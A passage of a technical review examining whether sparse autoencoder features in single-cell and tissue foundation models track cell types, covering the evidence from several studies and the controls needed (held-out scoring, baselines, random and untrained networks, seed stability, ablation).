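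Schuster concludes that SAEs have no advantage over these simple baselines for recovering known variables. The results were nearly tied even though the SAEs had many more candidates for a match. Their dictionaries had 3,000 to 75,000 entries, while an embedding of 150 numbers has at most 150 principal components.

The cell type's switches appear to be the one exception. For them, the SAE's correlation is much stronger than the others, but it is negative, so the feature tends to be active when the programme is off. This value is hard to interpret because the table is meant to show the highest correlations, and some of the thousands of features should correlate positively.

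The simulation may also be a hard case for sparse codes. About 30 of the 100 programmes are on in every cell, and the embedding has more dimensions than there are programmes, so the programmes need not be stored in superposition. On tissue images, SAE features clearly beat principal components in the BioScore benchmark.

### Local and global features in bone marrow

Schuster then applied an SAE to multiDGD's embeddings of real bone-marrow cells and sorted the 5,318 live features into two groups. Of these, 908 (17 per cent) are "local", meaning that their average activation is higher in one cell type than in the others. The other 4,410 are "global". Two more training runs with different random starts gave almost the same numbers.

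A feature is local if exactly one cell type passes this test:

difference in average activation − 1.96 × (sum of the two standard errors) ≥ 0.05

The test compares averages, so it doesn't measure selectivity or coverage. Suppose a feature averages 0.5 in 2,000 monocytes and 0.4 in 20,000 other cells, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in both groups. Subtracting 0.03 for the standard errors from the difference of 0.1 leaves 0.07, so the feature counts as local even though it is active almost everywhere.

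The opposite error is also possible. A feature that is active at strength 1 on 4 per cent of monocytes, and on no other cell, averages only 0.04 in monocytes, which is too low to count as local. It goes into the global group despite its perfect selectivity, because "global" means every live feature that is not local.

Such features could be common. With 186 of 5,318 features active per cell, the average feature is active in 3.5 per cent of cells, so most global features can't be active in every cell. Schuster notes that many features active in a small fraction of cells did not cluster with cell types, which suggests that they track states shared by several types. The 17 per cent is not a reliable count of the features that belong to one type.

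The share also depends on the network. Schuster trained a second SAE on the same cells, using embeddings from Geneformer, a transformer for single-cell data, and only 409 of its 7,073 live features (6 per cent) were local. Schuster suggests that cell types may be harder to separate in Geneformer's 896 dimensions than in multiDGD's 20. Relative dictionary size is another possible cause, since both dictionaries had 10,000 entries, 500 times the length of multiDGD's embedding but only 11 times the length of Geneformer's.

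### Three kinds of B cell and the path to red blood cells

The best examples of local features are feature 1500 for transitional B cells, 1238 for naive CD20+ B cells and 5205 for B1 B cells. Within each feature's cell type, Schuster compared the genes of cells where the feature was strong with the genes of cells where it was weak, then matched the genes to the Gene Ontology, a public catalogue of gene functions whose entries are called GO terms.

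Each feature varied with a process within its cell type. Feature 1500 was associated with the response to interferon beta, a signalling protein that affects how transitional B cells develop. Feature 5205 was associated with receptors that recognise microbes. Feature 1238 was associated with a chemical change to the proteins that package DNA, which Schuster links to cell ageing. Cells in which feature 1238 was highly active also had less accessible DNA.

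For feature 1238, that last comparison was between 35 cells with high activation and 3,483 with low activation. This imbalance suggests that the feature was inactive in most naive B cells, so it may be selective but have poor coverage. If so, "a feature for ageing naive B cells" would describe it better than "a feature for naive B cells".

Feature 2306, which follows red blood cell development, shows how cell types can share a feature. Schuster looked for features that were more active in the red blood cell line than elsewhere and that rose at every stage from stem cell to mature cell. There were 44 candidates, so no single feature was the only one to track this process. Schuster chose 2306 because raising it in stem cells moved their embeddings furthest towards mature red blood cells.

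Because the feature is also active in NK cells and some CD8+ T cells, Schuster raised it there too and compared the genes that multiDGD then predicted. In NK cells, the affected genes included some for oxygen transport, as in developing red blood cells, and some for killing other cells. In CD8+ T cells, they included genes for calcium signalling. Schuster interprets feature 2306 as a general concept involving ion balance and gas transport, which both red blood cell development and cell killing need. If so, the feature would mostly track one group of related processes, even though it is active in several cell types.

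This reading depends on GO terms, but Schuster's automated analysis attached at least one to 82 per cent of the live features, with an average of 95.5 per feature. The analysis tested at least 2,499 terms at a p-value threshold of 0.01. If the p-values were not corrected for the number of tests, about 25 terms would pass by chance for a meaningless feature. A GO term is therefore weak evidence that a feature has only one meaning.

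### Precision and expert labels in immune cells

Schuster's averages can't show what share of the cells that activate a feature belong to one type. This share is the feature's precision, which Claye, Marschall and colleagues (2025) measured directly in *Discovering Interpretable Biological Concepts in Single-cell RNA-seq Foundation Models*. They used scVI, which represents each cell with 50 numbers, and scGPT, a transformer that uses 512. Their main dataset had 592,317 immune cells of 45 types.

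Claye and colleagues call a feature tissue-specific if at least 70 per cent of the cells that activate it come from one tissue. By this kind of rule, a large proportion of the features in both models were specific to a cell type. This is better evidence of selectivity than Schuster's test, although up to 30 per cent of the active cells can be of other types, and features pass more easily for common types than for rare ones.

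The rule does not account for how much of a cell type a feature covers. The scGPT dictionary had 4,381 live features, with 80 active per cell, so each type could have dozens of features that cover different parts of it.

The researchers asked an immunologist to interpret 20 random features and 20 random dense units from each model without knowing which were which. For each one, the immunologist received the genes that most affected its activation. To find these genes, the researchers took the ten cells with the highest activation and matched each with the three most similar cells in which the feature or unit was inactive. They then replaced the highly activating cell's gene values, one at a time, with those from a similar cell and measured how far the activation fell. Genes that merely accompany the real cause of the activation score low.

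In both models, the immunologist could interpret more features than dense units. A test against GO terms gave the same ranking. But nearly half of the features had no interpretation from either the expert or the GO terms. The expert's results are also only a rough estimate, because one person judged 20 items per group.

The labels included both cell types and processes. One scVI feature had the label "plasmacytoid dendritic cells", a specific immune cell type, although some of its genes did not fit. Another had the label "cytotoxic lymphocyte", which describes a function that NK cells and CD8+ T cells share. Other features tracked the release of chemokines, which attract immune cells, or the presentation of foreign molecules on a cell's surface.

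Two scGPT features had labels for cells that should not be in an immune dataset. One label was "myocytes", which are muscle cells, and the other was a late stage in the development of skin-like tissue. Stray RNA from surrounding tissue or a few mislabelled cells could explain these labels. In either case, each label describes the genes behind the feature rather than the type of the cells that activate it.

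The SAE did not make cell types easier to classify. Claye and colleagues trained linear classifiers to distinguish seven immune types, using either all the SAE features or all the dense units of scGPT. Accuracy was 0.86 with features and 0.87 with dense units, as expected if the dense units already contain the information in rotated form. SAE features are useful because each one is easier to describe, not because they separate the types better.

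### Nearly every feature is enriched for some type

*Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (Kendiukhov, 2026) reports the highest share of features enriched for a cell type. Kendiukhov trained SAEs on every layer of Geneformer and scGPT and tested their features on 3,000 immune, kidney and lung cells of 56 types. At layer 7 of scGPT, 2,028 of 2,048 features (99 per cent) were enriched for at least one type.

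Enrichment is a much weaker property than selectivity because a feature can be enriched for ten cell types at once. Even if each feature were enriched for only one type, 2,028 features over 56 types would average 36 features per type, which rules out a one-to-one match.

The SAE's inputs weaken the result further. Transformers for single-cell data treat a cell as a list of genes and compute an embedding for each gene. Claye and colleagues used one summary embedding per cell, but Kendiukhov trained on the gene embeddings. For scGPT, his 3,000 cells gave 3.56 million gene embeddings, or about 1,190 per cell, and each embedding has 32 active features. The average feature is therefore active at about 19 genes per cell (1,190 × 32 / 2,048).

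At that rate, most features are probably active somewhere in most cells, and cell types can differ only in how often or how strongly each feature is active. For example, a feature that responds to cell-division genes will be enriched in any type that divides quickly. At the same layer, only 32 per cent of features matched a known gene set in any of five databases, which suggests the cell-type test was much easier to pass.

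Kendiukhov trained the main set of SAEs for Geneformer only on K562, a leukaemia cell line, yet reports that their features comprehensively cover the cell types in immune, kidney and lung samples. A dictionary trained on a single cell line cannot have learned a separate feature for kidney cells or T cells. The features are more likely to follow gene programmes that are active in K562 cells and, to different degrees, in other cell types.

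### What the ablation ratio measures

Kendiukhov also tested whether features affect the network's output. He set 50 features at layer 11 of Geneformer to zero, one at a time, then ran the remaining layers and measured how much the predictions changed. The specificity ratio is the average change at genes in the feature's annotated gene set divided by the average change at all other genes. The median ratio was 2.36, and 6 of the 50 features had a ratio above 10.

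A median of 2.36 means that removing a typical feature from this group changes the predictions for its own genes about 2.4 times as much as those for other genes. This is evidence that the feature is linked to a gene set, but it doesn't measure whether the feature tracks a cell type, because the ratio compares genes within cells and not cells of different types.

Very high ratios can also come from a tiny denominator. The feature with the highest ratio, 114.5, changed its own genes by 0.208 and other genes by only 0.002. A feature for cell division changed its own genes far more, by 2.799, but its ratio was only 7.6 because it also changed other genes by 0.367.

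Kendiukhov chose the 50 features for their rich annotations, not at random. His follow-up, *Causal circuit tracing reveals distinct computational architectures in single-cell foundation models* (2026), measured how much such a choice matters in a related test, which removes one feature and traces the effect on features in later layers. The removed and affected features shared an annotation in 52.4 per cent of pairs when the removed features were well annotated, and in 21.5 to 26.3 per cent, still more than chance, when they were drawn at random.

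At layer 7 of scGPT, where 99 per cent of features were enriched for a cell type, the same ablation gave a median ratio of 0.98. None of the 50 features tested affected its own genes twice as much as other genes. Kendiukhov attributes this to the test's inputs, which set every gene to 1 because the real expression levels had not been saved. The effect of ablation in scGPT is therefore still unknown, and the Geneformer ratio can't support the scGPT enrichment.

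He also compared the features with 50 SVD axes in each layer and found that 99.8 per cent of Geneformer's features did not align with any of them. However, about 98 per cent would fail this test whatever they represented. Alignment required a cosine similarity above 0.7, and at most two directions at right angles to each other can be that close to the same axis, so 50 axes could match at most about 100 of a layer's 4,608 features.

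### Steering cell identity

If a cell type had its own feature, changing that feature should change the cell's type. *Dissecting and Steering Cell Identity in a Single-Cell Foundation Model Using Sparse Autoencoders*, an ICLR 2026 workshop paper, tried this on AIDO.Cell, a transformer that processes about 19,000 genes per cell. The paper reports that about 64 per cent of sparse autoencoder features had significant Gene Ontology annotations, compared with about 34 per cent of dense units.

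The comparison supports the claim that features are easier to link to known biology than dense units are, but it does not show that sparsity is the reason. Yanovsky's project log, *Dissecting AIDO.Cell* (2026), describes a further test with ICA, which also finds new axes but without a sparse dictionary. The post *SAEs on AIDO.Cell* (2026) reports that ICA's annotations were almost exactly as specific as the SAE's.

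The example features in that post are mostly programmes, such as aerobic respiration, cell cycle regulation and the response to viruses. Two relate to B cells. One is labelled "germinal center formation", which takes place in lymph nodes, although the SAE was trained only on immune cells from blood. As with the myocyte feature, the label comes from the genes.

In *Steering single features* (2026), Yanovsky multiplied individual features' activations by a constant. Doubling the B cell identity feature raised the predicted activity of genes for B cell signalling, and multiplying the feature by −2 lowered that activity. Amplifying a viral defence feature, by contrast, suppressed the antiviral genes.

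The genes affected were the ones expected from the labels, which is stronger evidence that the features are usable controls than the mirror-image results Yanovsky cites. Adding and subtracting any direction will give mirror images if the later layers respond roughly linearly. Neither result shows whether the B cell feature is inactive in other cells.

Shifting one cell type towards another took many features. Yanovsky used an optimiser to find feature multipliers that would move the embeddings of CD4+ T cells towards the average CD8+ T cell, with an L1 penalty to keep the number of changes small. According to *Steering cell identity* (2026), 931 of 1,144 cells (81 per cent) moved closer, mostly by modest amounts. The optimiser changed 51 features substantially, including some for cell killing and CD8+ T cell activation. The genes CD8A and CD8B, which define the target type, barely changed.

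The method could not have found a feature that is active only in CD8+ T cells, so the result does not show that no single feature represents them. Such a feature has an activation of zero in the starting CD4+ T cells, so no multiplier can change it. The optimiser could only adjust features that were already active in those cells, which favours programmes that the two types share.

Success also depended on the target. *Latent vs. expression objective* (2026) reports that when the optimiser targeted the gene activity of CD8+ T cells instead of their embedding, the predicted gene activity moved much closer to the target, but 83 per cent of cells moved away from the CD8 embedding. A feature that appears to control cell type in the embedding may therefore have little effect on the genes that biologists use to define the type.

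### One type, several laboratories

Even a selective feature may track a cell type in only some datasets. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable Features in Single-Cell Foundation Models* applied SAEs to scGPT and scFoundation and found features that captured both biological and technical signals. Many features captured cell types across several studies, but they often did not combine this information into one general representation.

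Technical signals are differences caused by how a laboratory prepared or sequenced its samples. If an SAE learns a separate plasma cell feature for each of two laboratories, neither feature covers all plasma cells, but each would score perfectly in a test that used only data from its own laboratory.

A later workshop version, which adds Geneformer, reports that changing such features can reduce unwanted technical effects while preserving the main biological signal. So some technical features must be separate enough from the biological ones to be changed without much damage.

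Claye and colleagues looked for stable features by training SAEs on two immune datasets and pairing the most similar decoder columns. Some pairs clearly had the same meaning. In one of these, the two features shared none of their ten most important genes, but the genes came from the same family. Matches were better in scVI than in scGPT, perhaps because scGPT's inputs for the two datasets had only 250 genes in common.

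### Images of single blood cells

An image model can also receive one cell at a time. In *CytoSAE* (2025), Dasdelen, Lim and colleagues applied an SAE to a network for microscope images of blood cells, with each image centred on one cell. Their method attributes each feature to small patches of the image, which here are parts of a cell instead of groups of cells.

When each input is one cell, a feature may track the whole cell's appearance or only part of it, such as a lobed nucleus or the granules in the cytoplasm. Several types of white blood cell have granules, so a feature that tracks granules would be polysemantic if features are matched to cell types, but monosemantic if they are matched to cell parts.

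Medical experts confirmed that features matched recognisable aspects of cell shape, including in bone-marrow images the SAE wasn't trained on. Like the pathologists' ratings in *Histoscope*, this doesn't show that a feature tracks a single cell type.

### Whole types, parts of types and shared programmes

Schuster's 17 per cent of local features and the large proportion of type-specific features that Claye and colleagues report can both be correct, despite their apparent disagreement, if many features are active in a small part of one type and nowhere else. Such a feature passes a precision test but can fail a test based on the type's average. A good share of features would then belong to one type without being active throughout it.

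The features that researchers examined in detail fit this pattern. Feature 1238 seems to track a state within naive B cells, while feature 2306 and the "cytotoxic lymphocyte" feature track functions that several cell types share. Most of the named features in AIDO.Cell are also programmes. These examples are not a random sample, and nearly half of the features in the blinded study had no clear meaning.

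The typical interpretable feature in a single-cell model is therefore more likely to represent a gene programme or a cell state than a cell type. Some programmes occur in only one cell type, so their features can be mistaken for cell-type features, especially when a test ignores coverage. Some features may track a whole cell type, but none of these studies reports both precision and coverage for such a feature.

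## Controls that a claim of monosemantic features must pass

A feature can reach high precision and coverage for reasons largely unrelated to sparse coding or to what the network has learned. For example, it may simply be the best match among thousands of candidates, or an untrained network might give the same result. Researchers have developed controls for these problems, mostly on language models, but the studies of tissue and single cells have applied only some of them.

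### Choosing a feature on one dataset and scoring it on another

A feature should be chosen on one set of samples and scored on another, because the best match to plasma cells among thousands of features will look better than it is. Even if 3,072 features were all unrelated to plasma cells, the best of them would still correlate with the plasma cell count at about 0.35 across 100 independent patches. On 100 new patches, that feature's expected correlation is zero.

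In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared ways of reading 113 yes-or-no properties of text from the activations of the language model Gemma-2-9B. For each property, they picked the method with the best AUROC on validation data and reported its AUROC on separate test data. They did this first with only conventional classifiers to choose from, then again with classifiers built on SAE features added.

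When training data were plentiful and balanced, an SAE classifier had the best validation score for 14 of the 113 properties. Yet adding SAE classifiers to the pool slightly lowered the average test score. Validation scores alone could not have revealed this drop, because adding classifiers to the pool cannot lower the best validation score.

The new samples should also differ from the old ones in properties that the feature could be tracking instead of cell type. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that detected the phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99 in English text but only 0.64 after translation into French. The feature was tracking the English phrase, and testing only in English could not have shown this. In tissue, a plasma cell feature might depend on one hospital's stain. Neighbouring patches share both stain and cells, so researchers should split the data by patient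 and preferably by hospital.

The dense and sparse sets should also contain the same number of candidates, which is why Vilars and colleagues sort every dictionary into the same number of groups. Drawing 384 SAE features at random to match 384 dense units would put the SAE at a disadvantage, because an SAE is meant to give each concept its own feature and a small sample discards most of those features. It is fairer to add rotated or random directions to the dense units until both sets have 3,072 candidates.

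### Simpler methods as baselines

Sparsity may also get credit for a separation that any good change of axes would produce. Comparing SAE features with PCA and ICA components tests for this, but the results so far conflict. Principal components scored far below SAE features in BioScore but almost matched them in Schuster's simulation, and ICA's annotations were about as specific as the SAE's in AIDO.Cell. The comparison therefore needs to be run on each network, even if SAE features did well on another.

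A supervised probe guards against a different error, assuming that the best feature captures everything the embedding contains about a cell type. Kantamneni and colleagues used five kinds of probe, including logistic regression, regression on principal components and small neural networks. Their SAE classifiers used the 16 or 128 features whose average activation differed most between the two classes.

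They expected the SAE to help most in difficult conditions, so they tested small training sets, rare classes, wrong labels and shifts in the data. On average, the SAE did not help in any of them. They also compared eight SAE designs from 2023 and 2024. The newer ones did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant.

A weak baseline can make SAE classifiers look better by comparison. SAE classifiers that could use each feature's highest activation anywhere in a text beat last-token probes on 19.6 per cent of 60 datasets. When the researchers added a baseline probe that could also combine information from the whole text, the SAE classifiers' share of wins fell to 8.7 per cent.

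The usual defence of SAEs is that they find features without labels, while a probe needs labels for every category. This matters in biology, where a dictionary might contain a feature for a cell state that nobody has labelled. Kantamneni and colleagues describe their study as one data point about the usefulness of SAEs, and note that even a perfect set of features might help a classifier only slightly.

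They also report that, in a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, a single SAE feature did better than logistic regression on the sentences that the dataset had mislabelled. A majority vote of three language models determined which sentences those were. An SAE can therefore do worse than a probe on average and still have some very good features. But doing worse on average does count against a claim that one feature contains all of the network's information about a category.

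### Random dictionaries

A dictionary with tens of thousands of entries may contain a good match for almost any category, even if training has taught it little. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this on Gemma-2-2B with dictionaries of 73,728 features. They trained three kinds of restricted SAE alongside the ordinary ones:

- The frozen decoder keeps its random starting directions, and only the encoder learns.
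- The frozen encoder keeps its random weights, so training can change only the thresholds and the decoder.
- The soft-frozen decoder can learn, but each direction must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

Their main comparison shows small gaps between ordinary and restricted SAEs:

| Test | Ordinary SAE | Restricted SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
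| Accuracy of predictions from a written description of the feature | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Accuracy of a classifier that uses one feature | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Success at changing one fact and leaving others intact | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The closest matches mostly came from the soft-frozen decoder, which is far from random. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting direction can still have a similarity of up to 0.6 to any direction perpendicular to that start, whereas two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02. The soft-frozen decoder can therefore learn a great deal, and its encoder, which determines when a feature is active, is trained without constraint.

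The frozen encoder is a better test of whether selectivity can arise by chance, because random weights largely determine when each feature is active. With 225 active features, its best single features classified text with an accuracy of 0.65, worse than the ordinary SAE's 0.70. Karvonen and colleagues also found an accuracy of about 0.65 for the best single dense units of the same model. Only about 30 per cent of the frozen encoder's features had a description that predicted their activity with an accuracy above 0.7, where guessing would give 0.5.

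These results weaken the case for relying on the usual tests, but they don't show that trained features are no better than random ones. Korznikov and colleagues say the same and present their work as a critique of evaluation methods. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, an audit of SAEBench, Chanin also puts part of the blame on the tests. The audit found that targeted probe perturbation and spurious correlation removal failed several checks at their standard settings, and that the other scores were noisier than researchers had assumed.

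Korznikov and colleagues tested SAEs on artificial data built from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. Each SAE had exactly 3,200 entries. When all directions were equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9 per cent of them, while three other designs recovered almost none but still explained about 67 per cent of the variance. When some directions were much rarer than others, TopK recovered 43 per cent and the other designs 7 to 9 per cent, nearly all of them common ones. Good reconstruction is therefore poor evidence that an SAE has found a rare cell type, such as mast cells.

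### Untrained networks

Even a feature that beats every random dictionary may reflect structure in the data rather than something the network learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested for this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* by training SAEs on Pythia language models with random weights and 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

For 100 features from each SAE, one language model call wrote a description from examples, and another used the description to predict where the feature was active. In the largest model, the prediction scores for trained and random networks overlapped, but in the smallest models the random networks scored lower. Scores were near chance only in a control where every occurrence of a word entered the network as fresh random noise.

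A short calculation makes the result less surprising. Suppose the input x is already a sparse mixture of directions, so that x = Dz with few nonzero entries in z. A layer with random weights W gives

Wx = (WD)z

The directions have changed, but the sparse code z is the same, so an SAE can still find it. Heap and colleagues also ran small simulations in which a random network with ReLU units seemed to make its input sparser. They leave open which effect explains their main result.

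The same could happen with cells. Even before a network processes the data, plasma cells differ from other cells in their gene counts, and lymphocyte nuclei are dark in the image. An SAE on an untrained network might therefore find features for both, and those features could be perfectly selective. So this control tests the stronger claim that the network learned to represent plasma cells, not the claim that a feature tracks them.

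Defenders of SAEs object to how the study scored its features. In the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, commenters point out that features of random networks often respond to a single token, and that such features are the easiest to describe and predict. One commenter quotes a 2023 test in which Bricken and colleagues ran an SAE on a random one-layer model, found many single-token features, and could not make much sense of the others.

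Paulo and Belrose (2026) warn in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations* that a score based on written descriptions depends on how good the description is as well as on how interpretable the feature is.

Heap and colleagues have evidence that supports the defenders. They measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. The spread grew from layer to layer in trained networks but stayed low in random ones, so the features differed in a way the usual score did not show. An equivalent check in tissue would test how well simple measures of colour and texture predict a feature's activation, in both the trained network and an untrained copy.

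Le and colleagues compared PLUTO with DINO, which is a weaker control than an untrained network because DINO has learned a good deal from photographs. Testing an untrained PLUTO would show how much of the plasma cell signal comes from the stained image and the network's architecture alone.

### Features that recur and subspaces that recur

A feature found in one training run might not appear in the next. If it doesn't, it is only one of several ways to divide up the embedding, and treating it as one of the network's own units would be a mistake.

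*Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reports that SAE training gave robust results across two random seeds. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) found much less agreement between larger TopK dictionaries trained on the same data in the same order, with only the random starting weights differing.

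Each feature in one SAE was paired with a single feature in another, once by encoder weights and once by decoder columns. A feature counted as shared if both pairings agreed and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7. By this rule, two SAEs shared 42 per cent of their 32,768 features on Pythia-160M and 30 per cent of 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B. Across nine runs on Pythia, about 35 per cent of the features in a typical SAE appeared in no other.

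Some features found in only one of the two SAEs were easy to interpret, so a clear meaning does not guarantee that a feature will recur. One such feature responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity with an accuracy of 0.87. Its closest match in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on the language model GPT-2 to estimate how often each feature reappears. They called a feature stable if it had a match in at least 95 per cent of the other runs, and unstable if it had one in at most 5 per cent. The design of the SAE made a large difference:

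| SAE design | Average active features | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 0.83 | 81% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU, which learns a threshold for each feature | 58 | 0.88 | 62% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.89 | 52% | 9.8% |

More training reduced the unstable share of the TopK features, but the share levelled off at about 8 per cent after 10 billion tokens.

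Removing stable features harmed reconstruction and next-token prediction much more than removing unstable ones, even though the researchers removed four unstable features for every stable one to allow for their less frequent activity. The features that carry most of the signal therefore tend to recur across seeds, which is the best reply to the concern that features depend on the seed. But unstable features were active on only 0.18 per cent of tokens on average, against 0.44 per cent for stable ones, so features for rare cell types may be among those at risk of not recurring.

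Different SAEs often recover the same subspace, the set of all combinations of a group of directions, even when their individual features differ. Suppose that some variation among B cells fills a plane in the embedding. One SAE might cover the plane with three features at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and another with three at 60, 180 and 300 degrees. Each feature's best match in the other SAE then has a cosine similarity of 0.5, so none counts as shared. Both sets still span the plane and can represent every B cell in it.

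Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data in 32 dimensions. They gave 80 features their own directions and confined another 20 to a shared plane. The 80 reappeared in nearly every run, while the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. In GPT-2, individual unstable features did not match across runs, but the main directions of the unstable features from one run accounted well for those from other runs.

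A subspace that recurs across training runs is evidence that the embedding represents differences among B cells. It doesn't support a claim that there is a feature for naive B cells, because the next run may divide that subspace into different features. This division seems especially likely to vary for cell states that change gradually, such as the stages of red blood cell development.

Feature stability also distinguishes trained networks from random ones. In a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable features fell sharply, while scores based on written descriptions could stay high.

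The amount of training data matters too. Ghosh and colleagues compared SAEs trained on smaller samples with one trained on 500 million tokens, using Paulo and Belrose's matching rule with a similarity threshold of 0.7. These are their results for Gemma-2-2B:

| Training tokens | Shared features, BatchTopK | Shared features, ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2.2% | 28.4% |
| 25 million | 16.9% | 41.1% |
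| 50 million | 28.9% | 47.3% |

Reconstruction at 25 million tokens was already close to that of the full SAE, so it cannot show whether the features have settled. Pairing a feature with one from another SAE isn't enough either. At 5 million tokens, the encoder and decoder pairings agreed for 67 per cent of the BatchTopK features, though few passed the similarity threshold. One loose match between the ReLU SAEs paired a feature for the word "average" with a feature for mathematical formatting.

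Biological SAEs often train on far fewer inputs. Le and colleagues used 1.1 million patches, about 360 per dictionary entry, which is similar to the smallest of these language model runs, with at most 305 tokens per entry. SAE-1736 still had a close counterpart in an SAE trained on other data, so it passes a test that many features fail. The score for the islet cell match in BioScore varied about threefold between seeds, so that match is far less secure.

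### The whole range of activations

Top examples can make a mixed SAE feature look pure, just as they can for a dense unit. The following invented feature is active on 1,000 patches:

| Activation | Patches | Average activation | Share with plasma cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 100 | 10 | 95% |
| Medium | 300 | 3 | 60% |
| Weak | 600 | 1 | 20% |

A pathologist who views the feature's top 20 patches would see plasma cells in about 19 of them. But only 395 of the 1,000 patches that activate the feature contain any, so its precision is about 40 per cent.

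Weak activations should arguably count for less because they contribute less to the reconstruction. Weighting each patch by its activation raises the plasma cell share to 64 per cent. That is a fair description of what the feature mostly represents, but it is still far below the 95 per cent among the top examples.

The removal experiments by Fereidouni and colleagues show why the range matters. Their partial method reduces each activation according to how typical its value is of the target category. If a value is nine times as likely under the target category as under all the others together, the method cuts the activation by 90 per cent. In 38 of 40 comparisons, this method was more selective when applied to SAE features than to dense units.

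When the features most active for the category were instead set to zero, the SAE did better in only 19 of 40 comparisons, no better than chance. This is probably because many of those features also served other categories at other strengths, and setting them to zero removed their effect on all of these categories.

Written labels can also be wrong when they are based on only a few examples. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that identified places in Italy with an AUROC of 0.989, although its automatic label was "names of researchers and scientific authors". A sound check uses examples from every level of activation, including inputs on which the feature is inactive. Measuring coverage requires these inactive inputs because top examples alone are not enough.

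### Whether the network uses the feature

A feature can track a cell type perfectly without affecting anything the network does. Suppose a later step computes a score from the embedding x with the weights w, so that the score is w · x. A feature with activation z and decoder column v adds zv to the reconstructed embedding. Setting it to zero changes the score by

−z (w · v)

If w and v are at right angles, the change is zero, however closely z follows plasma cells. The embedding contains the information, but this step does not use it.

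A feature may also correlate with a category because it responds to something else that often occurs with that category. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that separated human from AI-written text with an AUROC of 0.82. It mostly responded to full stops and other punctuation, and the AI-written texts in that dataset ended with a full stop more often. Their logistic regression probe had picked up the same cue, so using a better classifier doesn't prevent this problem.

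If ablating a feature causes a large, specific change in the output, that is evidence that the later steps rely on what the feature represents. A result of no change is harder to interpret, because if ten features track the same cell type, the other nine may be enough to preserve the output. Kendiukhov notes that the effects of removing several features together remain unexplored.

Steering shows whether a feature can push the output in the expected direction, but not whether the network normally relies on that feature. A researcher testing either claim should also make the same change to random features with similar activity, because any large disturbance to an embedding can alter the output.

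Successful editing does not establish that the SAE learned the right features, either. In one test, Korznikov and colleagues replaced some of the feature activations for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". The edit succeeds if the model then outputs Japan as the country Paris is in but still outputs French as the language spoken there. The soft-frozen SAEs performed as well as the ordinary ones, with scores of up to 0.78. SAEs with completely frozen decoder directions scored 0.57 to 0.62, against 0.72 to 0.74 for ordinary ones, so learned directions do help.

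In single-cell models, features can have biological annotations without reflecting regulatory mechanisms. Kendiukhov looked for features tied to individual transcription factors, the proteins that switch genes on or off. He reports biological annotations for 45 to 59 per cent of features but regulatory specificity of only 6.2 per cent. When a factor's activity changed, the features mostly followed the cell's overall shift to a new state rather than the genes that factor controls.

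In many tissue studies, the embedding comes from the network's last layer, so there are no later layers to test. Ablation can then only show whether a classifier trained on the embedding uses the feature, as in the tissue fold experiment by Kim and colleagues. Causal evidence is necessary to claim that the network "recognises plasma cells and uses them to grade the tumour", but not to claim only that a feature detects plasma cells.

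### A checklist for published claims

- What is the full list of categories, and does it include the cell types most easily confused with the target?
- Did the researchers choose the feature on some patients and report precision and coverage on others?
- Did dense units, principal or independent components and random directions get as many candidates as the SAE?
- How close does the feature come to a supervised probe on the same test samples?
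- Does an untrained copy of the network give a similar feature?
- Does the feature itself recur across several seeds, or only the subspace around it?
- Do the examples cover weak activations and inactive inputs as well as the strongest activations?
- If the claim is about what the network uses, does removing the feature change the relevant output more than removing random features of similar activity?
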